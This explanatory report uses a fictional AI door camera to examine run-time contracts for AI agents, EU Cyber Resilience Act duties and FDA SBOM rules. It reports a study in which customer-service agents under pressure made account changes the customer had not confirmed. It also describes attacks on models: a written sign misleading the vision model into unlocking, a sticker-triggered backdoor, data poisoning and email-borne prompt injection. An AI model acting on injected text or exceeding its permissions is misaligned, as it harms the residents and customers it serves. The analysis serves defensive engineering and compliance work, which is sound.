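| Preconditions | What must hold when a session starts | The camera has a clear view |
| Hard rules | What the agent must never break | No unlocking without confirmation |
| Soft rules | What it may break briefly | Alerts have at most 20 words |
| Recovery | What to do after breaking a soft rule | Ask the model for a shorter alert |

Both kinds of rule can be either invariants, which concern the system's state, or governance policies, which limit actions such as tool use and spending.

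Let $C_{\text{hard}}(t)$ be the share of hard rules that the agent meets at step $t$, and $C_{\text{soft}}(t)$ the share of soft ones. An agent satisfies the contract to the degree $(p, \delta, k)$ over a session of length $T$ if, given the preconditions, both of these hold:

$$\Pr\left[C_{\text{hard}}(t) = 1 \text{ for all } t \le T\right] \ge p$$

$$\Pr\left[\text{whenever } C_{\text{soft}}(t) < 1-\delta,\; C_{\text{soft}}(t') \ge 1-\delta \text{ for some } t' \text{ from } t \text{ to } \min(t+k,T)\right] \ge p$$

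The parameter $p$ is the minimum probability that a session is compliant, $\delta$ is the share of soft rules the agent may break without having to recover, and $k$ is the number of steps it has to recover. Suppose the camera has four soft rules, $\delta = 0.25$ and $k = 3$. If it breaks two rules at once, it must be breaking no more than one within three steps. A buyer might not realize from the word "recovery" that the camera may keep breaking one rule indefinitely.

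The probability also covers a whole session. If the camera met its hard rules for 99 per cent of visitors and its failures were independent, it would have only an 82 per cent chance of handling 20 visitors in a day without a violation.

A supplier that quotes these three numbers should define them, because published definitions differ. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes $1-\delta$ as a confidence level and $k$ as a window length. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes $k$ as a number of consecutive observations and $\delta$ as a limit on drift, which is a score for how far an agent has moved from its expected behaviour.

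Bhardwaj, then a solution architect at Accenture, tested his own enforcement library on seven models from six vendors. He ran 1,980 sessions on a benchmark of 200 scenarios he had also created. Agents with contracts met their hard rules, which are never supposed to be broken, 88 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Recovery succeeded in 17 to 100 per cent of cases, and enforcement added less than 10 milliseconds per action.

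The paper emphasises that the library detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Those agents had nothing to check their soft rules, so they could hardly have detected the violations. The result shows that the checker works, but not that the agents behaved better.

Bhardwaj also derives a limit on drift. If drift follows a particular random process, growing at rate $\alpha$ while recovery counteracts it at rate $\gamma$, its long-run average is $\alpha/\gamma$. His rule for designing contracts, $\gamma > \alpha$, keeps that average below 1, which is a weak requirement because the drift score can't exceed 1 by definition. The experiments give a more useful bound, below 0.27.

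*Agent Contracts* (2026) addresses a related problem by limiting the time and resources that an agent may use or pass on to other agents. These limits could cap what the camera spends on a hosted model, but they would not improve the descriptions.

### When several parts must comply

The camera's alert passes through the image model, a text filter and the program that contacts the resident. If each complies with its contract for 90 per cent of visitors, and their failures are independent, all three comply for $0.9^3 = 72.9$ per cent of visitors.

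Without independence, the answer could be anywhere from 70 to 90 per cent. Out of 100 visitors, each part fails on ten. If they all fail on different visitors, 30 visitors encounter a failure and 70 do not. If they all fail on the same ten, 90 do not. For $m$ parts with compliance rates $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the general limits are

$$\max\left(0,\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i-(m-1)\right)\;\le\;\Pr[\text{all comply}]\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

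With four parts at 75 per cent each, the lower limit is zero, so the individual rates guarantee nothing about the whole.

Bhardwaj's first paper multiplies the rates and the probability that each handover between agents works. This requires independence and four conditions on how the agents fit together, such as one agent's output meeting the next one's preconditions. The follow-up tested whether independence holds in 18,000 tasks that one agent passed to another. The three researchers registered their plan in advance and scored the results with code rather than a model.

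The two agents' failures were strongly dependent. When both agents ran the same Mistral model, both failed 90.0 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Using two different models reduced this dependence significantly. Choosing the second model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses.

Shared failures do no harm where every part has to comply, because they raise the joint compliance rate above 72.9 per cent, but they are dangerous where one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. For example, the manufacturer might install a second copy of PorchWords and treat a visitor as a courier only if both copies agree. If each copy wrongly accepts 10 per cent of strangers and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept only 1 per cent. With the overlap measured in the experiment, both would wrongly accept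 about 9.5 per cent, so the second copy would catch almost none of the first copy's mistakes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often parts comply together and calculating the lowest joint rate consistent with those measurements. Suppose every pair of the camera's three parts complies together for 88 per cent of visitors. The image model complies for 90 of 100 visitors, and each of the other parts fails on two of those 90, so all three comply for at least 86. They can't all comply for more than 88, so the measurements narrow the range from 70–90 to 86–88 per cent.

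The full method also allows for sampling error. It guaranteed a joint rate of only 24.55 per cent for a four-part chain when it used measurements of single parts and pairs. Adding measurements of groups of three raised this to 41.16 per cent. The guarantee applies only while the mix of tasks, arrangement of agents and model versions stay the same, so an unannounced update to PorchWords Cloud would void it.

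### How programs use contracts in practice

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether real programs enforce the rules they need. It covers 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems, including Codex and Gemini CLI, call a language model and use its answer.

The main difficulty was that the code doesn't show which checks are missing. The researchers used AI agents to describe the purpose of each call and derive the contract it needed. The agent that derived the contract never saw the code. Another agent extracted the rules the program actually enforced, and another compared them with the contract. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the results.

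The study distinguishes three levels of assurance:

- **Prompt-only:** the program states the rule to the model and never checks the answer.
- **Code-checked:** the program tests the answer and rejects or repairs a violation.
- **Capability-bound:** the model can't break the rule because it lacks the means, for example because the program never gives it the relevant tool.

Programs enforced 78 per cent of their existing rules in code or by withholding capabilities. But 63 per cent of the rules that the calls needed were not fully met, most often because a check covered only some cases. Although 82 per cent of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3 per cent met their whole contract. Of the rules that required a capability limit, 25 per cent had one, 40 per cent had only a code check, and 8 per cent had only an instruction in the prompt.

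Some of the checks treat a missing or unclear answer as approval, which would be a serious flaw in a lock. STORM, a program that writes articles, asks a model whether a topic is acceptable and rejects it only if the answer starts with "No", so even a refusal to answer counts as approval. An optional safety check in Gemini CLI allows an action if the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. A camera that unlocked a door for anyone not described as a "stranger" would have the same flaw, because an empty description would unlock it.

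Of the 1,697 gaps, 114 concerned a missing rule that would have blocked or limited an attack or a harmful error, and the rest were less serious. The researchers grouped the 114 into 60 faults and triggered 38 of them. Small code changes stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases and blocked 23 completely, including variants. The rates depend on the researchers' judgment of which rules a call needs, and commercial products may differ. However, the difference between having checks and having the right ones is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of those judgments were disputed.

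### Three ways to control the lock

The same levels apply to the camera's unlock request:

| Level | What the manufacturer does | How a stranger could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | Tells the model to write "courier" only when certain | The model makes a mistake or obeys a sign |
| Checked by code | Sends the request only after a recent confirmation | The check has a bug, or the resident believes a wrong description |
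| Capability withheld | Gives the camera no means of opening the lock; the resident uses a phone | The resident believes a wrong description |

Withholding the capability has the same effect as removing the camera from the lock's list in the smart-home framework. It is the safest choice, but users lose the convenience of a door that opens by itself.

*Concordat* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that can look up information at any time but receives the tools for changing an order or account only after the customer agrees. When simulated customers applied pressure, a standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent made none. With cooperative customers, neither the standard agent nor the Concordat agent made unconfirmed changes.

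The Concordat agent completed seven fewer Haiku runs under pressure than the standard agent. The standard agent passed 13 runs that the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of these, the Concordat agent handed the conversation over to a person after several refusals, while the standard agent made the change without permission, which the benchmark counted as success. Costs differed little. The first Haiku test under pressure cost $1.64 with Concordat and $1.76 without it, and the GPT-4.1 test cost $3.47 with it and $3.13 without it.

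The equivalent for the camera would be a permission to unlock that lasts only a few seconds after the resident confirms. This would keep a stranger out when nobody is paying attention to the phone, but it would not protect a resident who reads "courier at the door with a parcel" and presses yes without looking at the picture.

### Rules about what is true

A checker can enforce "never open without confirmation" because it can observe both events. Like the fog node in the smart home, it can't enforce "open only for couriers", because it can observe only the word "courier". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that harms that depend on meaning need a separate check on content. When they ran ContrAgent on 571 recorded conversations, it found 87 per cent of the unsafe ones. In those it missed, the harm depended on meaning rather than procedure.

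The manufacturer could write "the description is correct" into the contract as a guarantee or as an assumption. The checker cannot evaluate it as a guarantee. If it is an assumption, a wrong description releases the camera from its guarantee, so the camera satisfies its contract even when it opens the door to the stranger in the orange jacket. A firm could therefore avoid breaking a promise by moving whatever is hard to guarantee into the assumptions. To prevent this, another party has to guarantee each assumption, but PartCo has promised nothing about couriers.

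*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses a similar problem that arises when one program converts another's output. In its example, a policy approves a payment to a merchant's alias, but a compromised program replaces the alias with an attacker's bank account and signs the result. The signature is valid, so checking it doesn't reveal the substitution. The system therefore also requires signed evidence from a trusted directory that the alias belongs to that account. In Zheng and Yang's own simulations, it prevented every harmful action in 2,560 attacks.

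This works because a directory can hold the correct answer, but no comparable directory exists for what a picture shows. A delivery firm could confirm a one-time code that the courier enters at the door, but then the lock would rely on the code instead of the model. Zheng and Yang explicitly don't claim to prove that information from a trusted source is true.

A contract can also require less of the model. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes contracts that accept a range of outcomes, including declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Under such a contract, the camera could write "not sure, please check" without a violation. This helps when the model is unsure, but the orange jacket may cause it to give a wrong answer with high confidence.

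Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a tool that tests whether an agent does what it claims and analyses records of its actions. Red Hat notes that an agent can declare one capability and execute another. Such tests could expose false claims about the camera's functions, but a finite test would still be limited in what it can prove about rare visitors.

### Guarantees that don't depend on the model

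Careful design can make some guarantees possible even if nobody promises anything about the model. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automatically braking car that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera containing a learned model. The camera has no guarantee, but the radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow.

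The car takes the middle of the three estimates. When both guaranteed sensors are accurate, the middle value must be accurate, however wrong the camera is. The engineers can prove this without testing the model, and use their tests for other conditions. In simulation, this approach gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing.

A lock could require two of three signals: a courier description, a valid delivery code and the resident's confirmation. A wrong description alone could then never open the lock, and the manufacturer could promise this without knowing how PorchWords works. The promise holds only if the other two signals don't depend on the description. If the resident confirms because the alert reads "courier", one mistake by the model produces two signals and opens the lock.

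Bensalem and colleagues argue more broadly that safe agents need at least three layers of probabilistic contracts, because information becomes available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit several rooms. Before the robot moves, one layer can check that the plan respects rest periods. Once the robot has sensor data, another can detect that a room is closed for a medical procedure. While the robot moves, a third can control its speed. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption, which lets engineers calculate a probability for the whole system.

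The paper is right that a check made before the robot sees the room can't establish whether the room is closed. This means checks have to happen at different times, but it doesn't show that they need separate components. The paper allows one component to perform all three stages, which it treats as implicit in that component. It leaves open how to estimate the probabilities when observations depend on each other, and how to keep guarantees valid as conditions change.

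For the door camera, one layer could enforce the household's delivery hours and another could relock the door after ten seconds. The layer between them would have to assess the situation at the door. If a light sensor detected that the picture was too dark for the model, this layer could withdraw permission to unlock. In daylight, it would still have only the model's own description of the person in the orange jacket.

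## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the camera maker

Run-time checks can limit what the door camera does, but they are optional. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) will soon require the manufacturer to secure the whole camera, including the parts it buys from others. The Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or to a network.

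The Act entered into force in December 2024 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, even in products they sold before that date.

Under the European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, the Act's dates apply to each unit, not to a product line. A camera designed in 2025 but first supplied in January 2028 therefore has to meet all the requirements. The Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026. It is non-binding, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

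### The risk assessment

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to assess the camera's cybersecurity risks and include the assessment in the technical documentation. The assessment determines which of the security requirements in Annex I are relevant. The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* lists among them that products go on sale "without known exploitable vulnerabilities".

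The assessment must cover the camera's connection to the lock. In the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union warns that attacks can pass through several products before reaching their target. A stranger holding a sign that reads "courier with parcel" poses this kind of risk, even if the code in both the camera and the lock works as written.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the final guidance, manufacturers must measure the remaining risk against an appropriate level of security, not against their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available measures don't reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

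Warnings to customers are a weak substitute for security measures in the product. The security company SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) gives the example that a note telling customers to use a product only in trusted networks does not replace authentication. By the same reasoning, telling residents in the manual to check every picture would not make up for a lock that opens for anyone with a sign.

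The camera also probably needs a stricter assessment than most consumer products, because Annex III lists security cameras among "important" products. Manufacturers of these products can assess conformity themselves if they apply a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If they apply neither a harmonised standard nor a recognised alternative, an independent body must assess the product.

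By 27 July 2026 the Commission had cited no such standard for the Act, although several drafts were mature, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu. *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), by the software company noze, lists further standards as due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the Act applies in full. The manufacturer would therefore be unwise to plan on self-assessing the camera.

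After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or longer if people can expect to use the camera for longer. The period can be shorter only if the camera's expected use is less than five years. Orrick notes that the manufacturer must regularly check whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same ones is not enough. Once the manufacturer hears about orange jackets, it would not meet this duty by running the same 3,000 pictures again.

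### Whether the SBOM must list the weights

Annex I, Part II requires the manufacturer to draw up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components the camera's software uses directly. The Act has no list of fields comparable to the G7's, but it allows the Commission to specify the SBOM's format and contents.

The Act doesn't mention model weights. It defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and software as the part of such a system that consists of computer code. In its March draft, the European Commission explains that computer code can generally mean machine code or source code, both of which are sets of instructions. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so on a literal reading, a weights file is not software, and the SBOM only has to list the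 program that loads it.

This reading would, oddly, make the same model a component in one camera but not in another, because some tools compile a model and its weights into machine code. It also fits poorly with the recital on AI systems, in which the European Union names data poisoning as a vulnerability that some manufacturers must assess. Those manufacturers would have to assess a model for poisoning but could leave it out of their SBOM.

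Neither Orrick nor SCHUTZWERK reports that the final guidance settles the matter. A draft standard couldn't settle it with legal effect either, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. The manufacturer should still list the weights, because an extra entry takes almost no work and without it the manufacturer would struggle to show how it tracks faults in the part that identifies couriers.

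Requiring only top-level dependencies may do more harm. PartCo's PorchWords is a direct dependency of the camera, but ModelCo's PictureWords is one level further down. The manufacturer could therefore list the PorchWords weights and meet the legal minimum without naming the original model, the same omission Cursor made with Kimi.

The household has no right to see the SBOM, and manufacturers don't have to publish it. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, can request it to check compliance. Authorities can also collect SBOMs for selected product categories to study how much the EU depends on particular components. They may share those results only in anonymised and aggregated form.

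The manufacturer has a stronger claim to information from PartCo. Annex II requires the maker of a component to give integrators the information they need to comply with the Act. This would be a good basis for asking where PorchWords came from, but only if PorchWords is a product under the Act. If PartCo supplies only weights, whether PorchWords is a product again depends on whether weights are software.

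### When a hosted model is part of the camera

The Act treats some remote servers as part of the product under the name "remote data processing". SCHUTZWERK lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
- Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions.
- The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or someone did so under its responsibility.

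The hosted camera meets the first two. Any function is enough for the second, not only the main one, and a manual alternative doesn't automatically change the result. The manufacturer therefore couldn't rely on the fact that residents can look at the pictures themselves. The third condition depends on who developed the software, even if the servers belong to someone else:

| Arrangement | Likely status |
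|---|---|
| The manufacturer runs PictureWords in its own program on rented servers | Part of the camera |
| PartCo develops a description service for the manufacturer, to its requirements | Part of the camera |
| The manufacturer subscribes to PorchWords Cloud, which PartCo sells to anyone | A third-party service |

A common arrangement falls between the last two. PartCo might fine-tune the model on the manufacturer's porch pictures but run it with the same software it uses for every customer, so that only the weights are specific to the manufacturer. If weights are not software, PartCo has developed no software on the manufacturer's behalf, and the model does not count as part of the camera. The definition doesn't mention fine-tuning, so a court could plausibly decide either way.

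If the hosted model is part of the camera, the manufacturer must secure the server software to the same standard as the camera. If it is a third-party service, the Act's product requirements don't apply to it. PartCo may instead have duties under NIS2, an EU directive on network security that covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. The Act therefore places the fewest requirements on the model when the manufacturer subscribes to it, which is also when the manufacturer knows least about it.

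The manufacturer still has to assess PorchWords Cloud. SCHUTZWERK describes third-party storage as a security-relevant dependency that manufacturers have to assess like any component, and PorchWords Cloud matters at least as much to a camera's security.

### Due diligence on a part that nobody can inspect

Article 13 requires due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. The recitals name four possible actions and require one or more of them, depending on the risk. For the camera's model, they would give mixed results:

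| Action | PorchWords in the camera | PorchWords Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Check for a CE marking, the maker's mark of conformity with EU rules | Useful if PartCo's file counts as software | Not available for a service outside the Act |
| Review the history of security updates | Shows whether PartCo maintains the file | Depends on what PartCo discloses |
| Search public vulnerability databases | May find flaws in the loading program, but few about one supplier's weights | Unlikely to find much |
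| Run additional security tests | Possible on the final file | Possible, but only for the current version |

Only the tests check how the model behaves, and a test on ordinary pictures would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by a sticker. A database search that finds nothing is weak evidence too, since few researchers will ever examine PartCo's file. A CE marking would show that PartCo had declared its product secure under the Act, but would not show that the model recognises couriers.

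The consultancy Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) recommends asking suppliers that rely on cloud services for evidence of their own due diligence, such as certification under the security-management standard ISO/IEC 27001, rather than accepting the cloud provider's certificate. Such evidence can show that PartCo protects its servers well, which makes tampering less likely, but it doesn't show how the model responds to a sign.

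The Act doesn't explain what to do when all these actions leave too much doubt. The most defensible answer, based on the rule on remaining risk, is that the manufacturer should limit the harm the model can cause. The manufacturer might never learn whether PorchWords has a backdoor, but it can document that the camera cannot open the lock, or that the lock also requires a delivery code. These measures work equally well whether the model is a file or hosted.

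The manufacturer must also continue its due diligence when the model changes. An update of any size that changes the camera's intended purpose or affects its compliance is a "substantial modification", and the manufacturer must assess the product as if it were new. Adding the unlock function through an update would very probably qualify, because new features are a typical source of additional risk, according to the recitals.

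Replacing the weights is a harder case. The code and the camera's purpose could stay the same while the new model follows instructions on signs that the old one ignored. The manufacturer would have to test the new weights to find out whether the risk had increased. With PorchWords Cloud, PartCo could replace the weights overnight, and the manufacturer would still have to keep its risk assessment accurate.

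### What counts as a vulnerability in a model

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require an error in the code. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions, and "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

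The CVE programme, which gives publicly known vulnerabilities identifiers such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4j, similarly defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Authorised organisations, often the product's own maker, apply the programme's rules and issue the identifiers.

CVE identifiers cover several kinds of AI flaw. CVE-2025-32434 concerns the PyTorch library, where loading a malicious model file could run an attacker's code. CVE-2025-32711 concerns the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could leak data after reading instructions hidden in an email. CVE-2019-20634 concerns an email filter from the security firm Proofpoint. Attackers could build a copy of the filter's learned model and use the copy to write messages that the real filter would rate favourably.

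All three identifiers refer to a product or library, not to a set of weights, which limits how well an SBOM works for models. If the identifier for the sign attack lists only the door camera, the maker of another camera that also contains PorchWords won't find the problem by searching for its own components.

Three faults in the camera show what the definitions cover. In the first, a flaw in the program that loads the weights lets an attacker take control of the camera with a specially made file. This is a vulnerability under both definitions, and PyTorch has had a very similar flaw. If the camera accepts only files that PartCo has signed, an attacker might not be able to reach the flaw, so it would not necessarily be exploitable in this product.

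In the second case, a stranger holds up the sign, the model writes "courier", and the camera sends an unlock request. No code has failed, but "susceptibility" is a broad word, and someone can clearly exploit this one. The recital on high-risk AI systems also supports treating this as a vulnerability, because it gives adversarial attacks (inputs designed to mislead a model) as an example of "AI specific vulnerabilities". The Copilot case is the closest CVE precedent, because that system also treated an outsider's text as something to act on.

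It is less obvious where the flaw is. PartCo could argue that a model that describes images should read signs, and that the mistake was connecting it to a lock. PartCo would probably be right. The manufacturer would then have a vulnerability in its own product, even if nobody could identify a defect in PorchWords.

In the third case, the model mistakes a harmless visitor in an orange jacket for a courier. The Act's definition of a cyber threat, taken from an earlier EU law, covers any event that could harm a system's users, which might include an accident. But the word "exploit" suggests that somebody has to take advantage of the flaw. A single wrong description that nobody can reproduce is better understood as an error than as a vulnerability, and it would probably not qualify for a CVE identifier.

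If orange jackets reliably produce the word "courier", however, a burglar can cause the error by wearing one. The manufacturer then knows of an exploitable vulnerability, and from December 2027 it may not put more cameras on the market until it has dealt with it. Whether a wrong description meets the definition therefore depends on whether people can cause it deliberately and whether the camera can open the door. For accidental errors, the recitals refer to the EU's general product safety rules.

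### Reporting an attack on the camera

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. They send each report through one online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a designated national incident-response team. The law-firm alert Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
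|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

A manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. Suppose a burglar uses the sign on Tuesday night and the household sends in the footage the next morning. If the manufacturer's staff confirm the attack at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the early warning is due by 3 p.m. on Thursday and the notification by 3 p.m. on Saturday. Staff should write down the time of confirmation themselves, because cyberresilienceact.eu reports that the platform does not yet record it. The manufacturer must also inform affected customers.

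The final report could be due long before anyone fixes the model, since retraining might take months. The manufacturer has 14 days to file the report once a mitigating measure is available, and turning off the unlock function is such a measure.

Finding a vulnerability does not by itself start the reporting deadline. If a researcher publishes a video of the sign opening her own front door, the manufacturer has a vulnerability to handle but no evidence of an attack. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said in a webinar that SCHUTZWERK describes that a published exploit does not make a vulnerability actively exploited if nobody has observed an attack. For a flaw in the loading program, the manufacturer must check whether the faulty code is in the camera, whether an attacker can reach it there, and whether someone is exploiting it.

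Attacks on a model could be hard to recognise. A break-in through the loading program may leave strange files or connections, but the sign leaves only an ordinary unlock request and a plausible description. The manufacturer would need the picture to see what happened, and with PorchWords Cloud it might also need PartCo's records. Thomas Murray therefore recommends a contract clause requiring suppliers to pass on reports promptly.

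A tampered model could also count as a severe incident. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who compromises a manufacturer's channel for releasing security updates. If an attacker used PartCo's update channel to install the backdoored model, the manufacturer could hardly avoid reporting it by arguing that weights are not malicious code. The definition also covers incidents that harm a product's ability to protect important functions, such as unlocking a door.

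National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main obligations, including reporting. Incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's request can lead to fines of up to €5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, and this could apply to a false SBOM. Authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines appears to apply only from December 2027, because the Act sets an earlier start date for the reporting article but not for the article on fines.

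### When nobody is responsible for the original model

Suppose ModelCo is a volunteer project that publishes PictureWords and earns nothing from it. The Act would place few or no duties on ModelCo. Free and open-source software counts as on the market only if its maker monetises it, for example by charging for it or by requiring users' personal data for unrelated purposes. The European Union adds that merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it, so Hugging Face wouldn't take on the duties either.

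An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use can be a "steward", with lighter duties. According to noze, a steward needs a cybersecurity policy, must handle vulnerabilities and cooperate with authorities, and can't be fined. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that stewards will have limited reporting duties from December 2027. Only legal persons can be stewards, so a hobbyist working alone who publishes a model would have no duties.

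It is unclear whether an open-weight model is open-source software. The Act's definition requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. A model may not meet this definition if its developer withholds the training code or forbids certain uses. If weights are software but PictureWords isn't open source, a company that released it for free as part of its business could have a manufacturer's full duties. If weights are not software, publishing them alone gives ModelCo no duties under the Act, whatever the licence.

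The duties then fall on the companies further along the supply chain. PartCo sells a modified version, so it would be the manufacturer of PorchWords if that file counts as software. The camera maker is responsible for the camera in any case. Orrick notes that a manufacturer does not become responsible for making an open-source component compliant as a separate item, but its own product, including that component, has to comply.

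Article 13 also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to inform the component's maker or maintainer, and to remedy the vulnerability in its own product. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation. For the sign attack, the camera maker would inform PartCo. It could also tell ModelCo if it knew that PorchWords derives from PictureWords.

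ModelCo wouldn't have to respond, and the volunteers may have moved on to another model. The manufacturer could correct faulty lines in an ordinary library itself, but with a compressed model it would have to retrain without the original data, replace the model, or restrict what the camera does with the description. If it retrained the model, the useful fix might be a set of new pictures, which is neither code nor documentation in the usual sense. Pictures from customers' porches could also raise data-protection problems.

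The Act provides some help with unmaintained components. The Commission can set up voluntary programmes in which third parties, including integrators, pay for a security attestation of open-source software. The camera maker could join its competitors in paying for an examination of PictureWords, but PartCo's version would still need a separate examination.

### The link to the AI Act

If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, the European Union also treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as far as its declaration of conformity covers the same points. The risk assessment must then consider attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

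This applies only if the camera is a high-risk AI system, and an ordinary door camera may well not be one. Even then, the shortcut covers only cybersecurity, while Article 15 also requires appropriate accuracy. A camera could be well protected against attacks that use signs and stickers and still describe too many visitors wrongly. According to Orrick, the final guidance left the relationship between the two laws for possible later guidance.

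### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers won several changes to the guidance between March and July. *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, reports that the Commission addressed five of the group's concerns. Two of these were that a security update to an older product could bring the whole product under the Act, and that every bug fix would restart the five-year support period. The Commission replied that only a substantially modified part has to comply and that minor updates do not automatically restart the period.

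Without the first of these answers, the manufacturer would have had a reason not to repair cameras sold before December 2027. Suppose it makes a large change to such a camera's unlock function to stop the sign attack. If this is a substantial modification, the changed part has to comply, but the manufacturer doesn't have to redesign the rest.

The Coalition also worried that companies would have to send fixes to a component's maintainer in a prescribed format. The Commission now accepts more flexible methods, including established processes for disclosing vulnerabilities. This especially helps with models, because nobody has agreed what a fix for a model should look like. The other two changes broadened the interpretation of open-source software to include common ways of sharing code and allowed some replacements of a whole product to count as spare parts.

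The Commission didn't resolve the objection that the Act overlaps with NIS2, so a cloud service that is part of a product may face duties under both laws. It also didn't exempt organisations from becoming stewards when they give open-source projects only incidental support, which could discourage companies from helping a project like PictureWords.

Finally, the Coalition still finds it unclear when manufacturers may reuse a risk assessment for similar products. According to Orrick's summary, they may do so if the differences between the products don't affect cybersecurity. The manufacturer could probably reuse the assessment for the same camera in another colour. It should not use one assessment for both an alert-only camera and a camera that opens the lock, even if both contain the same model.

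## United States rules for medical devices that contain AI

Since March 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to include an SBOM in their applications to sell a device in the United States. Congress created this requirement in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to write an SBOM, but they will have to give it to an authority only on request.

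The door camera is not a medical device, so this section's example is a fictional wound camera from the same manufacturer. A patient photographs a surgical wound at home, and the camera reports either "healing" or "possible infection". PartCo supplies the model, which it made by fine-tuning PictureWords on pictures of wounds.

### What section 524B requires

The section applies to a "cyber device", which meets three conditions:

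- It is or contains software that the applicant validated, installed or authorised.
- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

According to the FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough to meet the second condition, even if the manufacturer didn't intend the device to go online.

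The duties apply when a company files for permission to sell a device, and again if a later change to the device needs a new application. Most applicants use one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

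An applicant has to do four things:

1. Submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale.
2. Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and provide patches. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, and other unacceptable ones on a regular cycle.
3. Give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.
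4. Meet any further requirements that the FDA sets by regulation.

The law doesn't specify which fields an SBOM must contain. In nonbinding guidance, the FDA recommends the 2021 baseline fields, plus the level of support each component's maker provides and the date that support ends. It also recommends that manufacturers list known vulnerabilities, assess the risk of each, and explain why they can't supply any missing SBOM information. The FDA recommends giving users continuous access to the SBOM, whereas buyers in the EU have no right to see one.

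### If the SBOM is missing

The FDA may not fully review an application that lacks an SBOM. According to Blue Goat Cyber, a medical-device security firm, the agency began refusing to accept applications based on section 524B on 1 October 2023, and missing information can put an application on hold during technical screening.

The FDA can also reject a device later for inadequate security. Its guidance gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more data and, if the data are inadequate, would probably find that the software is not substantially equivalent to the older product.

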